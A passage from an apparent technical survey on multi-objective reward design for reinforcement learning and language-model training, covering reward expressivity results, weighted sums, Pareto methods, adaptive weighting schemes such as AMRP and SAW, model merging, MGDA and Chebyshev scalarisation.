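Some goals fail even the weaker test. If two actions are both optimal in some situation, any random choice between them is optimal too. Skalse and Abate give the example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, which no ordinary reward can make the only optimal policy. Another example is the instruction to always go in the same direction. If always going left and always going right are both optimal, so is switching between them. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) discusses a related result from 2021. In some environments, one can divide the policies into good and bad ones so that no ordinary reward scores every good policy above every bad one.

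Skalse and Abate prefer the stricter standard because training on complex tasks rarely finds the optimal policy, so the reward also has to rank the policies that training does find. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) adopts the same standard for the same reason. The collapsed mathematics models support this reasoning, since three of those runs ended with a lower weighted sum than another policy would have earned.

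However, the stricter standard can make a small mismatch look like a complete failure. Weights of 10 on accuracy and 1 on efficiency put the four policies in the running example in the correct lexicographic order, and misorder only mixtures with very similar accuracy. Skalse and Abate accept that large weights can approximate a lexicographic goal if the designers know roughly how high each return can go. They do not say how much designers lose by approximating an inexpressible goal with an ordinary reward.

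They also describe goals about what a system could do, such as always being able to return to its starting point. In a known environment, designers can list the situations from which the system can return and reward it for staying within them. But no single reward expresses the goal in every environment, so designers would need a new list for each one.

### The dispute over a single reward

Researchers also disagree about whether a single numerical reward is enough for intelligent behaviour in general. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argue in *Reward is Enough* (2021) that maximising such a reward can account for intelligence and related abilities, and that the reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), accept that it can represent such combinations but deny that weighted combinations are sufficient. They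 cite lexicographic preferences and policies that no choice of weights would select. Skalse and Abate's theorem supports them for goals about average returns.

The two sides also disagree about which problem is more general. Silver and colleagues treat learning with several objectives as a special case, and expect that methods designed for it won't carry over to other problems. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is the special case, because it is a list with only one entry. This is mathematically correct, but a system with a list of scores still needs a rule for choosing between policies. If the rule gives each policy an overall value, the system is again maximising one number, though that number may not be the expected total of the rewards received along the way.

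Vamplew and colleagues also draw on biology. Evolution may select for reproduction alone, but an animal has separate drives, such as hunger and thirst, and how it trades one off against another depends on its condition. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, also doubt that a single reward is enough, but they don't think having many drives proves it, because a fixed function can combine the drives into one number. If hunger is part of the animal's situation, the reward for food can depend on it. They argue instead from drives with lethal limits, such as when an animal must gather food while keeping its risk of death below a set level. This goal is constrained, and the best policy may be to forage only half the time, at random, whereas an ordinary reward always has at least one optimal policy that involves no chance.

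Other arguments from Vamplew and colleagues hold even if a weighted sum is the right goal. A system that learns about each metric separately can adapt quickly when people change their priorities, and it can report which trade-off led to a bad decision. A system trained only on the total has to learn again when priorities change. These are reasons to record the scores separately, which designers can do even if they still add them up.

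Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly when a single reward is enough. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between lotteries, where each lottery gives probabilities to histories, or records of everything the system observed and did. They prove that a single ordinary reward can represent the preferences if and only if these five axioms hold:

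- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Independence:** someone who prefers A to B still does so when a coin toss might replace either of them with the same third lottery, C.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
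- **Temporal γ-indifference:** adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, that depends only on that step.

The first four are the axioms of expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed. They ensure that we can give each history a number and rank lotteries by the average. The fifth ensures that this number breaks down into rewards that depend only on the current step. (The discount factor can vary from step to step, which is more flexible than the fixed discount that Skalse and Abate assume.)

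Bowling and colleagues show that constrained goals can violate independence and continuity. The running example violates both, again with an accuracy threshold of 0.5 and efficiency as the metric to maximise. Balanced is preferred to Quick because Quick misses the threshold. If a coin toss replaces each of them with Careful half the time, the mixture with Balanced has an accuracy of 0.675 and an efficiency of 0.44, and the mixture with Quick has 0.55 and 0.60. Both mixtures reach the threshold, so the one with Quick is now preferred for its higher efficiency, and this reversal violates independence.

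A team that follows Careful in 40% of runs and Quick in 60% has an accuracy of exactly 0.50 and an efficiency of 0.66, so it beats Balanced, which beats Quick. Adding any more Quick takes accuracy below the 0.50 threshold and makes the mixture worse than Balanced. Continuity requires some proportion at which the mixture and Balanced are equally good, but there is none.

Whether these violations matter depends on why the threshold exists. If a coin toss decides which team a client gets, it seems odd that the possibility of getting Careful should make Quick better than Balanced. But if the threshold is a limit on the total across all runs, such as total emissions, then lower emissions in one run allow higher emissions in another. The reversal is then reasonable, and the designers have good reason to reject independence.

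Completeness is also open to doubt. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) stress that anyone who writes an ordinary reward accepts all five axioms, whether they mean to or not. Abel, who also helped prove the theorem, and his two colleagues point to values such as happiness and justice, which some philosophers consider impossible to compare. Bowling and colleagues note that being unable to compare two options differs from being indifferent between them. Designers who have to release one policy must still choose, but they could do so without believing that one number measures both values.

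Together, the results of Bowling and colleagues and of Skalse and Abate narrow the dispute. If designers care only about their metrics' average returns, and an ordinary reward can express their goal, then some weighted sum can express it too, and they only have to find the weights. They need something other than a weighted sum if they want to guarantee that an average stays above a minimum.

More expressive ways of stating goals also have drawbacks. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 of them, including rewards with several objectives and formulas in temporal logic, which can state rules about the order of events. They found limits in many, and argue that none is both more expressive than all the rest and easy to optimise with current methods.

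### Concave regions and mixed policies

Vamplew and colleagues raise a common objection to weighted sums, which is that they miss policies in concave parts of the Pareto front. On a graph of the scores, such a policy lies in a dent, behind a straight line between two others. Balanced is an example. No other policy in the table dominates it, yet no set of non-negative weights, apart from all zeros, gives it the highest sum. (The weight on violations here means the size of the penalty.)

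To see why, compare Balanced with an even mixture of Careful and Quick:

| Policy | Accuracy | Collaboration | Efficiency | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.030 |
| Half Careful, half Quick | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.025 |

The mixture ties with Balanced on accuracy and does better on everything else, so it has a higher sum if any metric other than accuracy has a positive weight. The mixture's sum is the average of Careful's and Quick's sums, so at least one of them must also have a higher sum than Balanced. If only accuracy has a positive weight, Careful has the highest sum.

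The objection therefore holds if the team has to use one of the four policies every time. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* that weighted sums can miss Pareto-optimal policies when policies must be deterministic. This restriction can be realistic, for example when a system has to treat identical cases the same way.

If the team may choose at random, the mixture is also an available policy. It dominates Balanced, so Balanced is no longer Pareto-optimal and the weighted sum correctly excludes it. Random mixing removes every dent in this way. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) shows that the average returns of all policies, including random ones, form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents, and that the Pareto front lies on its boundary. Each Pareto-optimal policy therefore has the highest weighted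 sum for some choice of weights, a result that Qiu and colleagues credit to Lu and colleagues (2022).

However, the designers may still not get the policy they want. At an accuracy weight of 0.54, Careful and Quick tie, and every mixture of the two ties with them. At any other weight, one of the two beats all the mixtures. No weight makes the even mixture the only best policy, so even at 0.54 the details of training determine which of the tied policies the team gets. Qiu and colleagues describe this as a lack of control over the result.

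*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) shows that for any weighted sum of objectives, some deterministic policy does as well as any randomized one.

No such result holds for other rules that reward improvement on every metric. The best policy under such a rule may have to be random, but according to *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026), a mixture of at most K Pareto-optimal deterministic policies is enough when there are K metrics. For the constrained goal from earlier, the most efficient team with an accuracy of at least 0.5 uses a mixture of two, following Careful in 40% of runs and Quick in the other 60%.

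### When averages are the wrong thing to care about

The case for mixing assumes that only averages matter, but each user meets one outcome. Suppose every run scores exactly the figures in its row. Under the even mixture, half the users get a team that is right 80% of the time and half get one that is right 30% of the time. Under Balanced, everyone gets 55%:

| Measure | Half Careful, half Quick | Balanced |
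|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Average efficiency | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Lower of the two averages | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Average of each run's lower score | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Users for whom at least half the tasks are right | 50% | 100% |

The third and fourth rows differ only in when we take the average. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) distinguishes the return G, a list of scores that varies randomly from run to run, from the value of a policy, which is the average return, E[G]. If f is the function that turns a list of scores into a benefit, then f(E[G]) is the benefit of the average scores and E[f(G)] is the average benefit. The two are equal for a weighted sum but can differ widely for other functions.

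For a shared budget such as a yearly electricity bill, f(E[G]) is the sensible measure, because high and low runs cancel out. E[f(G)] is better when each user needs a usable result. In that case, the argument that the mixture dominates Balanced fails, so it no longer justifies accepting that weighted sums miss Balanced.

Attitudes to risk raise the same problem even with a single metric. Skalse and Abate compare a policy that always earns 5 with one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. The second has the higher average, 5.5, but a cautious person might prefer the first. Economists usually represent such caution with a function that rises more and more slowly, so that going from 5 to 11 is worth less than going from 0 to 5. Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor is at least 0.5, an ordinary reward can stretch or shift the total return but can't reproduce any other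 function of it across all conceivable runs, including this kind.

The best action can depend on what has already happened. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses to add 0 or 1. Always adding 1 gives an average total of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Adding 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1 makes the total 1 every time. If the designers subtract more than twice the variance from the average, the second policy is better, but an agent that ignores the first number can't follow it. Bowling and colleagues suggest including that number in the description of the agent's situation.

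Language models often have this information already, since the text so far records what the model has written. Skalse and Abate's result on risk has an exception that fits this case. If each situation can be reached in only one way, a reward can apply any function to the total. They consider the exception minor because designers would need detailed knowledge of the environment to write such a reward, and the reward wouldn't work in other environments. That objection is weaker when a program scores each finished response, as in GRPO.

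The designers in the running example could therefore set each run's reward to the lower of its accuracy and efficiency scores. Careful and Quick would each receive 0.30, Balanced 0.55 and Idle 0, so Balanced would rank first under a single-number reward. This doesn't contradict the theorem about weighted sums, which covers only goals that depend on average scores.

A reward that scores each run separately still cannot express a requirement on the average itself. If the violation rate across all runs must stay below 1%, for example, the score for one run does not reflect how much of that allowance the other runs have used.

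## Changing the weights during training

Designers can keep the weighted sum but change its weights during training. If format and length scores are nearly perfect while accuracy is falling, the training program can shift weight to accuracy before the model learns to give short, well-formatted wrong answers. Each response still gets a single reward, so the rest of the training algorithm stays the same.

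### How AMRP sets its weights

Yuan and colleagues, who observed that collapse in their own training runs, propose a method called adaptive multi-reward projection (AMRP). It assumes that higher is better on every metric and that the metrics have comparable scales, such as 0 to 1. After each batch of responses, the program updates a running average μ for each metric, which is 90% of the old average plus 10% of the new batch's mean. It also keeps a running estimate of the standard deviation, σ, and notes how much μ has just changed, Δ. From these it calculates three signals for each metric:

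shortfall: S = ln(1 + e^(5(m − μ)))

volatility: V = 1 + σ/(μ + 0.001)

progress: P = ln(1 + e^(−5Δ))

Here m is the mean of μ across all the metrics, and the constants are those used in the mathematics experiments. S is large for a metric that lags behind the others, and V is large for one whose scores vary a lot relative to their average. P is larger for a metric that is stagnating or falling than for one that is rising.

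Each metric's priority score is the product of three signals, U = S·V·P, so a metric gets the highest priority when several signals are high at once. With K metrics, a metric's new weight is K times its share of the total priority, which keeps the average weight at 1. No signal can reach zero, so every metric keeps some weight.

Suppose the team in the running example is drifting towards Quick, and the designers apply AMRP to accuracy, collaboration and efficiency, starting from equal weights. With invented averages and standard deviations, one update looks like this:

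| | Accuracy | Collaboration | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old average | 0.41 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Latest batch | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| New average (μ) | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Standard deviation (σ) | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Shortfall (S) | 1.70 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| Volatility (V) | 1.50 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Progress (P) | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Priority (U) | 1.83 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| New weight | 2.28 | 0.29 | 0.43 |

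With equal weights of 1, Quick scores 2.20 on these three metrics and Careful 1.60. With the new weights, Careful scores 2.10 and Quick 1.36, so training now favours the policy the designers want. Most of the change comes from the shortfall signal, which is 5.4 times as large for accuracy as for collaboration.

### Results with AMRP

Yuan and colleagues tested AMRP on Qwen3-4B-Instruct with the same accuracy, format and length rewards that had caused the collapse. They also tried two simpler rules from an earlier method, DRBO, one favouring low-scoring metrics and the other favouring metrics that had recently improved. The scores are averages over three sets of mathematics problems:

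| Weights | Accuracy | Format | Length | Plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 | 45.97 |
| Fixed and equal | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 | 75.35 |
| More for low scores | 43.52 | 97.03 | 96.91 | 79.15 |
| More for recent improvement | 51.15 | 95.59 | 95.48 | 80.74 |
| AMRP | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 | 66.75 |

Training with equal weights tries to maximise the plain mean, which ranks the model that solves 37.5% of the problems above the one that solves 60.7%. AMRP therefore changed the relative weights of the metrics rather than doing better at maximising the original sum. We prefer the result because we care more about accuracy than about format.

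The rule that favoured recent improvement beat fixed weights even on the plain mean. Training with fixed weights had therefore not found the best policy for those weights. Changing the weights during training can help a model avoid getting stuck on a worse policy.

The advantage over fixed weights seems solid, but the advantage over the untrained model is less certain. The main figures come from single runs, and Yuan and colleagues tried 12 AMRP settings, of which 60.72 was the best result. The other 11 gave accuracies between 54.45 and 59.09, all far above the 37.53 from fixed weights, but two were below the untrained model's 55.92. Removing any one of the three signals lowered accuracy to between 56 and 57, also within that range, so each signal's contribution is unclear. Yuan and colleagues also report no run trained on accuracy alone, which would show how much the format and length rewards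 still reduce accuracy.

AMRP's gain was smaller with other training algorithms. It raised accuracy from 52.54 to 57.24 under GDPO, which standardises each metric separately, and from 54.34 to 57.79 under PPO. In question answering with citations, on the dataset where fixed weights had done harm, AMRP raised the Llama model's correctness from 14.8 to 65.3, but the Qwen model's only from 18.0 to 23.5. On open-ended requests, where the metrics mostly rose together, it added less than a point to the average score.

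### Other signals for setting weights

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, use gradients to adjust the weights during training. Each metric's gradient gives the direction in which to change the model's parameters to improve that metric. If g_i is the gradient for metric i, the metric's influence is the inner product of g_i with the sum of all the gradients. A metric has a large influence if its gradient is large or if improving it also improves the others. After each step, the method multiplies each metric's weight by an exponential function of its influence, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

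Researchers trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clear reasoning, and changed the weights during training. The weight on conciseness soon fell from a third to about 0.2, and most of the difference was added to the weight on accuracy. The Pareto-optimal checkpoints averaged 83.6% accuracy, 650 tokens and a clarity score of 0.980. Fixed weights that favoured accuracy gave the same accuracy, but with 831 tokens and a clarity score of 0.948. However, in another experiment in the same paper, with different training settings, fixed weights reached 83.7% accuracy, 650 tokens and a clarity score of 0.970. Fixed weights with well-chosen training settings may therefore achieve much of what the changing weights did.

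Lu and colleagues also argue that fixed weights miss concave parts of the Pareto front, but this objection does not apply to policies that can choose actions at random, as language models do. The better reason to change the weights is that doing so alters the path of training.

Calculating a separate gradient for each metric is expensive. He and colleagues measured an increase of 159% to 189% in the time per training step with two rewards. Their own method, stage-aware weighting (SAW), adds less than 3%. It makes each weight proportional to the metric's coefficient of variation, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean. For a metric that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, this equals

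√((1 − p)/p).

A metric that responses satisfy 5% of the time has a coefficient of 4.36, and one that they satisfy 95% of the time has 0.23, so the rarer success gets 19 times the weight.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, propose a saturation-aware method that measures how close each metric is to its maximum. They standardise the metrics separately and set the weights to

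new weight = designers' weight × (1 − s)^γ,

where s is the average score as a fraction of the possible range, and γ determines how strongly the weights respond. With γ = 0 the weights are fixed, as in GDPO. In 15 comparisons on mathematics tests, the method was more accurate than GDPO in 12, though it exceeded the length limit more often in 10.

Wang and colleagues also compared several methods on one seven-billion-parameter model. Their method averaged 49.9% accuracy, SAW 47.4% and GDPO 42.6%. The untrained model scored 47.8%, but its answers were 2.6 times as long as those produced with their method. Each method had only two or three training runs, with standard deviations of about 2 points between runs, so the lead over SAW is uncertain.

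Some schemes that appear to adapt the weights leave the exchange rates unchanged. Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, standardise each metric within a group, then multiply it by a weight proportional to w_i·σ_i. The standardisation has just divided by σ_i, so the two cancel, and the advantage becomes

(R − mean of R) / (w1·σ1 + ... + wk·σk),

where R is the original weighted sum. Only the denominator differs from GRPO's. It is larger unless the metrics rise and fall together perfectly, so training takes smaller steps when they conflict. This may explain why accuracy on Qwen3-4B-Base was 42.2% with DVAO and 39.0% with the ordinary sum, but it is not evidence for changing the exchange rates.

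### Learning speed in place of importance

Fixed weights reflect a judgement about how much each metric matters. Most of the adaptive methods replace or modify that judgement based on which metrics are low, variable or slow to improve. In the AMRP mathematics experiment, accuracy was both the most important metric and the one that lagged, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a less important metric lags.

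Suppose the team in the running example has settled on Careful, with scores of 0.80 for accuracy, 0.50 for collaboration and 0.30 for efficiency. If we leave out volatility and progress, AMRP's shortfall signal gives these objectives weights of 0.29, 0.95 and 1.76. Careful then scores 1.23, Quick 2.62 and Idle 1.76. Training now favours both guessing and doing nothing over the policy the designers wanted, because Careful's high accuracy has lowered the weight on accuracy. If the team moved to Quick, the weights would shift back towards accuracy. The team might then alternate between the two policies or settle on a compromise, but at an exchange rate between objectives that nobody chose.

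Part of the problem is that AMRP compares raw scores. An efficiency of 0.30 may be excellent for difficult tasks, and the only policy in the table that reaches 1.00 does no work. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method has a similar limit, because training may not be able to usefully close the gap between a metric's current value and its maximum.

One reply is to keep the designers' weights as a factor, which AMRP and SAW allow and the saturation-aware formula includes. But the factor is only a starting point for the adjustment. If the designers give AMRP their weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the weights under Careful become 0.50 for accuracy, 0.66 for collaboration and 1.84 for efficiency, and Idle still beats Careful. Under the saturation-aware formula with γ = 1, the weight on accuracy falls from 0.50 to 0.10, while the weight on efficiency falls only from 0.30 to 0.21. In Yuan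 and colleagues' experiments, setting AMRP to favour accuracy two to one gave an accuracy of 60.19, no better than the 60.72 it reached with no preference set.

Designers can instead set a target for each metric. *JudgePanel* (2026), which trains a model to judge answers, adjusts each weight more the further its metric is from the target, and reports better results than with fixed weights. If the targets in the running example were an accuracy of 0.80 and an efficiency of 0.30, Careful would meet both, and efficiency would need no extra weight. Constrained optimisation, discussed later, uses multipliers that adapt to such thresholds.

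In a tool-calling experiment by He and colleagues, SAW moved weight from correct calls, the more important metric, to format, because the reward for correct calls levelled off after 25 to 30 steps while the format reward was still rising. This did no visible harm. Benchmark accuracy was 33.53% with SAW and 32.55% with ordinary GRPO for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 36.35% and 36.27% respectively for a three-billion-parameter one. A badly formatted call is probably useless, so the two goals hardly conflicted. But the models still failed about two thirds of the benchmark, so a reward can level off in training long before a model has mastered the skill.

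### When the slow metric is flawed

A low score may mean that a metric needs more attention, or that the metric is wrong. Li and colleagues' experiments include an example of a wrong metric, a planted reward for negative answers. Before training, only 0.7% of the smaller model's answers were negative, which gives a coefficient of variation of about 11.9. The model's pass@4 of 14% implies that at least 3.5% of its single answers were correct, so the coefficient for correctness was at most 5.3. On these figures, SAW would start by giving the flawed reward more than twice the weight of correctness. AMRP's volatility signal contains nearly the same ratio, so it would also favour the flawed reward.

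Actual training might differ from this calculation. Once negative answers became common, both methods would move weight back to correctness. But if correct answers had become rare by then, the change could come too late under ordinary GRPO, which cancels the weights in groups with no correct answers.

Wang and colleagues tested a different kind of flaw. They trained a three-billion-parameter model with rewards for correctness and length, and set the length reward to zero for a fixed share of responses, whatever their actual length. This makes the length metric look further from its maximum than it is. With 10% of responses affected, no method lost more than 0.4 percentage points of accuracy. With 30% affected, the losses were larger:

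| Method | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| GDPO, fixed weights | 5.9 |
| DVAO | 10.2 |
| SAW | 2.3 |
| Saturation-aware, γ = 0.25 | 2.7 |
| Saturation-aware, γ = 0.75 | 2.1 |

Training without the errors had raised accuracy by 10 to 12 points, so DVAO lost nearly all of its gain. The methods that do change the exchange rates lost less than fixed weights, which is the opposite of what the objection predicts. (Each figure comes from a single run.)

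The saturation-aware formula suggests why. Suppose every response would otherwise earn the full length reward. Setting 30% of the rewards to zero lowers the average to 0.7, and with γ = 0.75 the factor on the length weight rises from 0 to 0.41. The method does put more pressure on the faulty metric, which was the objection, but fixed weights would have kept that factor at 1. The result might be different for a flawed metric that starts far below its maximum. The errors also had no pattern that the model could easily learn to exploit, unlike a reward for negative answers.

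## Pareto methods

Weights, whether fixed or adaptive, set the exchange rates before anyone has compared finished policies. Pareto methods postpone that decision by searching for policies on or near the Pareto front and letting people choose one after seeing the outcomes. In the running example, the designers would get something like the table of four policies, with each score listed separately. They could then see how inaccurate Quick is, which they couldn't tell from its weighted sum.

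*On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (Abdolmaleki, Huang et al., 2021) divides the field into multi-policy algorithms, which try to cover the whole Pareto front, and single-policy algorithms, which train for one trade-off.

### Training over a range of weights

The most direct way to cover the front is to train a separate policy for each of many weight vectors. Suppose the designers consider only accuracy, with weight w, and efficiency, with weight 1 − w. They train eleven times, raising w from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. If training always finds the best of the four policies, it produces Idle for the first three values, Quick for the next three and Careful for the last five. No run produces Balanced, which lies in a dent in the front.

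All these runs are expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to get many trade-offs from one model. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, train a single policy whose prompt states the weights. For example, if a prompt starts by telling the model to be 80% harmless and 20% helpful, the reward during training is 0.8 times the response's harmlessness score plus 0.2 times its helpfulness score. The weights vary from prompt to prompt, so the model learns to follow them, and a user can later change the trade-off by editing the prompt.

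Training also requires choosing which weights to sample. Lee and colleagues found that sampling mostly near an even split worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness. For humour and helpfulness, it produced almost no range of trade-offs, and sampling near the extremes worked better. Their method, MAESTRO, therefore adjusts the sampling during training. At each step, it tests the current policy on a small batch with random weights, shifts the sampling towards weights with low scores, and trains on weights drawn from the new distribution.

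The effect of a weight of 0.8 depends on how much one score varies relative to the other. Abdolmaleki and colleagues avoid this by first calculating a separate improved policy for each objective, allowing each the same amount of change. They then train the real policy to imitate a weighted blend of the improved ones, so multiplying an objective's reward by ten doesn't change its influence.

### Merging trained models

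Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, found a cheaper way to get a continuous range of trade-offs. They start from one pretrained model and train a copy on each reward separately. With two rewards, this gives two sets of parameters, θ1 and θ2, which they average number by number:

θ = λ·θ1 + (1 − λ)·θ2.

Each value of λ between 0 and 1 gives a different model, and trying a new value requires no further training.

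The method averages the parameters of two neural networks, which may not give a working network. It relies on the hypothesis that the merged model scores at least as well on every reward as the same weighted average of the two models' scores. Picking one of the two models at random for each request, with the weights as probabilities, would give exactly that average, so under the hypothesis merging is at least as good as random mixing. Rame and colleagues prove that the hypothesis holds approximately in a simplified case, and expect it to hold when training moves the two models only a short distance from their common starting point.

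Lee and colleagues describe two successors. Bone Soups trains each copy on a mixture of the rewards, such as 70% of one and 30% of the other, and adjusts the merging formula to match. Multi-objective decoding blends the models' next-token probabilities instead of merging their parameters, so every model has to run for each token.

### Hypervolume

Comparing two fronts requires a measure of how good a whole set of policies is, usually hypervolume. Hypervolume is the size of the region of scores that at least one policy in the set matches or beats, measured from a fixed reference point. With two metrics, it is an area.

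For accuracy and efficiency in the running example, with the origin as the reference point, each policy covers a rectangle from the origin to its own scores, and overlapping parts count once. Up to an accuracy of 0.30, Quick has the highest rectangle, with an area of 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27. Balanced adds 0.25 × 0.58 = 0.145 between accuracies of 0.30 and 0.55, and Careful adds 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075 between 0.55 and 0.80. The total area is 0.49, or 0.42 without Balanced. Idle covers no area because its accuracy is zero.

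Rame and colleagues compared merged LLaMA-7B models with models trained separately for many weightings of two summarisation rewards, one for completeness and one for factual accuracy. They measured the area between each method's Pareto front and an ideal point, so lower scores are better. The merged models scored 0.367 on news articles and 1.176 on Reddit posts, while the separate models scored 0.340 and 1.186. Merging therefore did about as well with only two training runs.

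Lee and colleagues compared later methods on LLaMA-2-7B. These are the training costs for harmlessness and helpfulness:

| Method | How it produces a trade-off | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| One policy per weight vector | Eleven separate runs | 101.94 |
| Rewarded soups | Merges two models | 18.53 |
| Bone Soups | Merges two models trained on mixed rewards | at least 18.78 |
| Rewards-in-Context | Reads target scores in the prompt | 20.12 |
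| Panacea | Sets the weights inside the model's layers | 20.37 |
| MAESTRO | Reads the weights in the prompt | 8.95 |

MAESTRO also had the highest hypervolume on all three reported pairs of objectives, though on humour and helpfulness its front was about as good as that of Bone Soups. Giving the untrained model the same prompts barely changed its responses. In *MATO* (2026), prompting also gave poor control over the trade-off between helpfulness and humour, though its scores were high. The trained methods in that comparison gave smooth, evenly spread fronts but lower scores overall.

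### Improving every metric at once

Another family of methods uses the metrics' gradients. At each step, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) searches for a direction that improves all the metrics together. It uses the minimum-norm rule, which selects the shortest vector among all weighted averages of the gradients with nonnegative weights.

Suppose a model has two parameters, with accuracy gradient a = (1, 0) and efficiency gradient e = (−2, 1). A small step in direction d changes each metric at a rate equal to the inner product of d with that metric's gradient. A step along the average of the two gradients, (−0.5, 0.5), raises efficiency at a rate of 1.5 but lowers accuracy at a rate of 0.5.

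For two conflicting gradients, Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026), in *MGDA-Decoupled*, give the minimum-norm weights as a formula. The weight on accuracy is

(|e|² − a·e) / |a − e|² = (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7,

which leaves 0.3 for efficiency. The direction is 0.7·(1, 0) + 0.3·(−2, 1) = (0.1, 0.3), and a step along it raises both metrics at a rate of 0.1. No other direction of the same length gives a larger improvement in whichever metric improves least.

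If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, the shortest average has length zero and the algorithm stops. *Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update* (2026) calls such a point Pareto stationary. Where training ends therefore depends on where it starts. With exact gradients and small enough steps, a team that began at Careful could never move to Quick, because its accuracy would have to fall on the way, nor could a team move from Quick to Careful, because its efficiency would have to fall.

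Plain MGDA can stall before it reaches the best solution. Vári-Kakas and colleagues show this with two losses (scores to be minimised) that share the same best point. One loss forms a steep valley around a circle. Once the algorithm reaches the circle, that loss is close to its minimum and its gradient almost vanishes. The minimum-norm rule picks the shortest weighted average of the gradients, so it gives that loss nearly all the weight. The algorithm then barely moves, although both losses could still reach their best values together.

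Their remedy is to divide each gradient by its current loss before calculating the weights, then apply those weights to the original gradients. In the toy problem, this reached the shared optimum in 265 steps, versus 1,201 with equal weights. However, the step may no longer improve every metric. If the efficiency loss were ten times the accuracy loss in the example above, the weights would be 0.17 for accuracy and 0.83 for efficiency, and accuracy would fall.

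The gains on language models were small. Vári-Kakas and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2b on pairs of better and worse responses, with separate pairs for instruction following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness. GPT-4o compared the model's answers with the highest-rated ones in the dataset. The model's win rate minus its loss rate rose by 2.3 percentage points from 13.8%. This was the only statistically significant overall improvement among the methods they tried on that model.

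MGDA has worked less reliably in reinforcement learning. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, trained models on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, and tested nine ways of combining the rewards. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, accuracy fell by 0.42 from its peak under MGDA, compared with 0.14 under a plain weighted sum. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with the same training procedure, MGDA improved all three metrics, and the weighted sum was the only method that lowered one metric while raising others. The guarantee of joint improvement assumes exact gradients, but training estimates them from a limited number of sampled responses, which may explain part of the failure.

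MGDA also needs a separate gradient for every metric, each with one entry per model parameter. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) replaces this calculation with a formula that needs much less computation, but in Lu and Jiang's experiments the method failed to learn on either of these models. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) keeps the gradients but rescales them, and accepts user preferences so that it can target different parts of the front.

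### Minimising the largest shortfall

Chebyshev scalarisation (also spelled Tchebycheff) turns the list of scores into one number without adding them up. The designers choose an ideal point, usually the best value achievable on each metric separately. If z_i is the ideal value for metric i, J_i the policy's score and w_i a weight, the method minimises

the largest of w_i·(z_i − J_i).

In the running example, take ideal values of 0.80 for accuracy, 1.00 for collaboration and 1.00 for efficiency, with every weight equal to 1. The shortfalls are:

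| Policy | Accuracy | Collaboration | Efficiency | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Quick | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Balanced | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Idle | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The rule picks Balanced, which no weighted sum with non-negative weights would pick. Under this rule, a high score on one metric can't make up for a very low score on another, so Quick's empty messages no longer offset its wrong answers.

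The choice still depends on the weights. If the designers raised the weight on efficiency from 1 to 1.2, Balanced's largest shortfall would rise to 0.504 while Quick's stayed at 0.50, and the rule would pick Quick. It would pick Careful if the weight on accuracy were above 2.8. The ideal point can also be gamed, because its two values of 1.00 come from Quick and Idle.

As with maximin, the result changes if only average scores matter. In that case, a team that follows Careful in 36% of runs and Quick in the rest beats Balanced, because the team's largest average shortfall is 0.32.

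Lu and Jiang tested a smooth version, in which the smaller shortfalls also have some influence. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base it reached an accuracy of 0.44, compared with about 0.36 for the weighted sum and 0.54 for training on accuracy alone. But its responses were three to four times as long as those from Lu and Jiang's own method, an adaptive weighting that reached 0.42.

### Pareto-guided optimal transport

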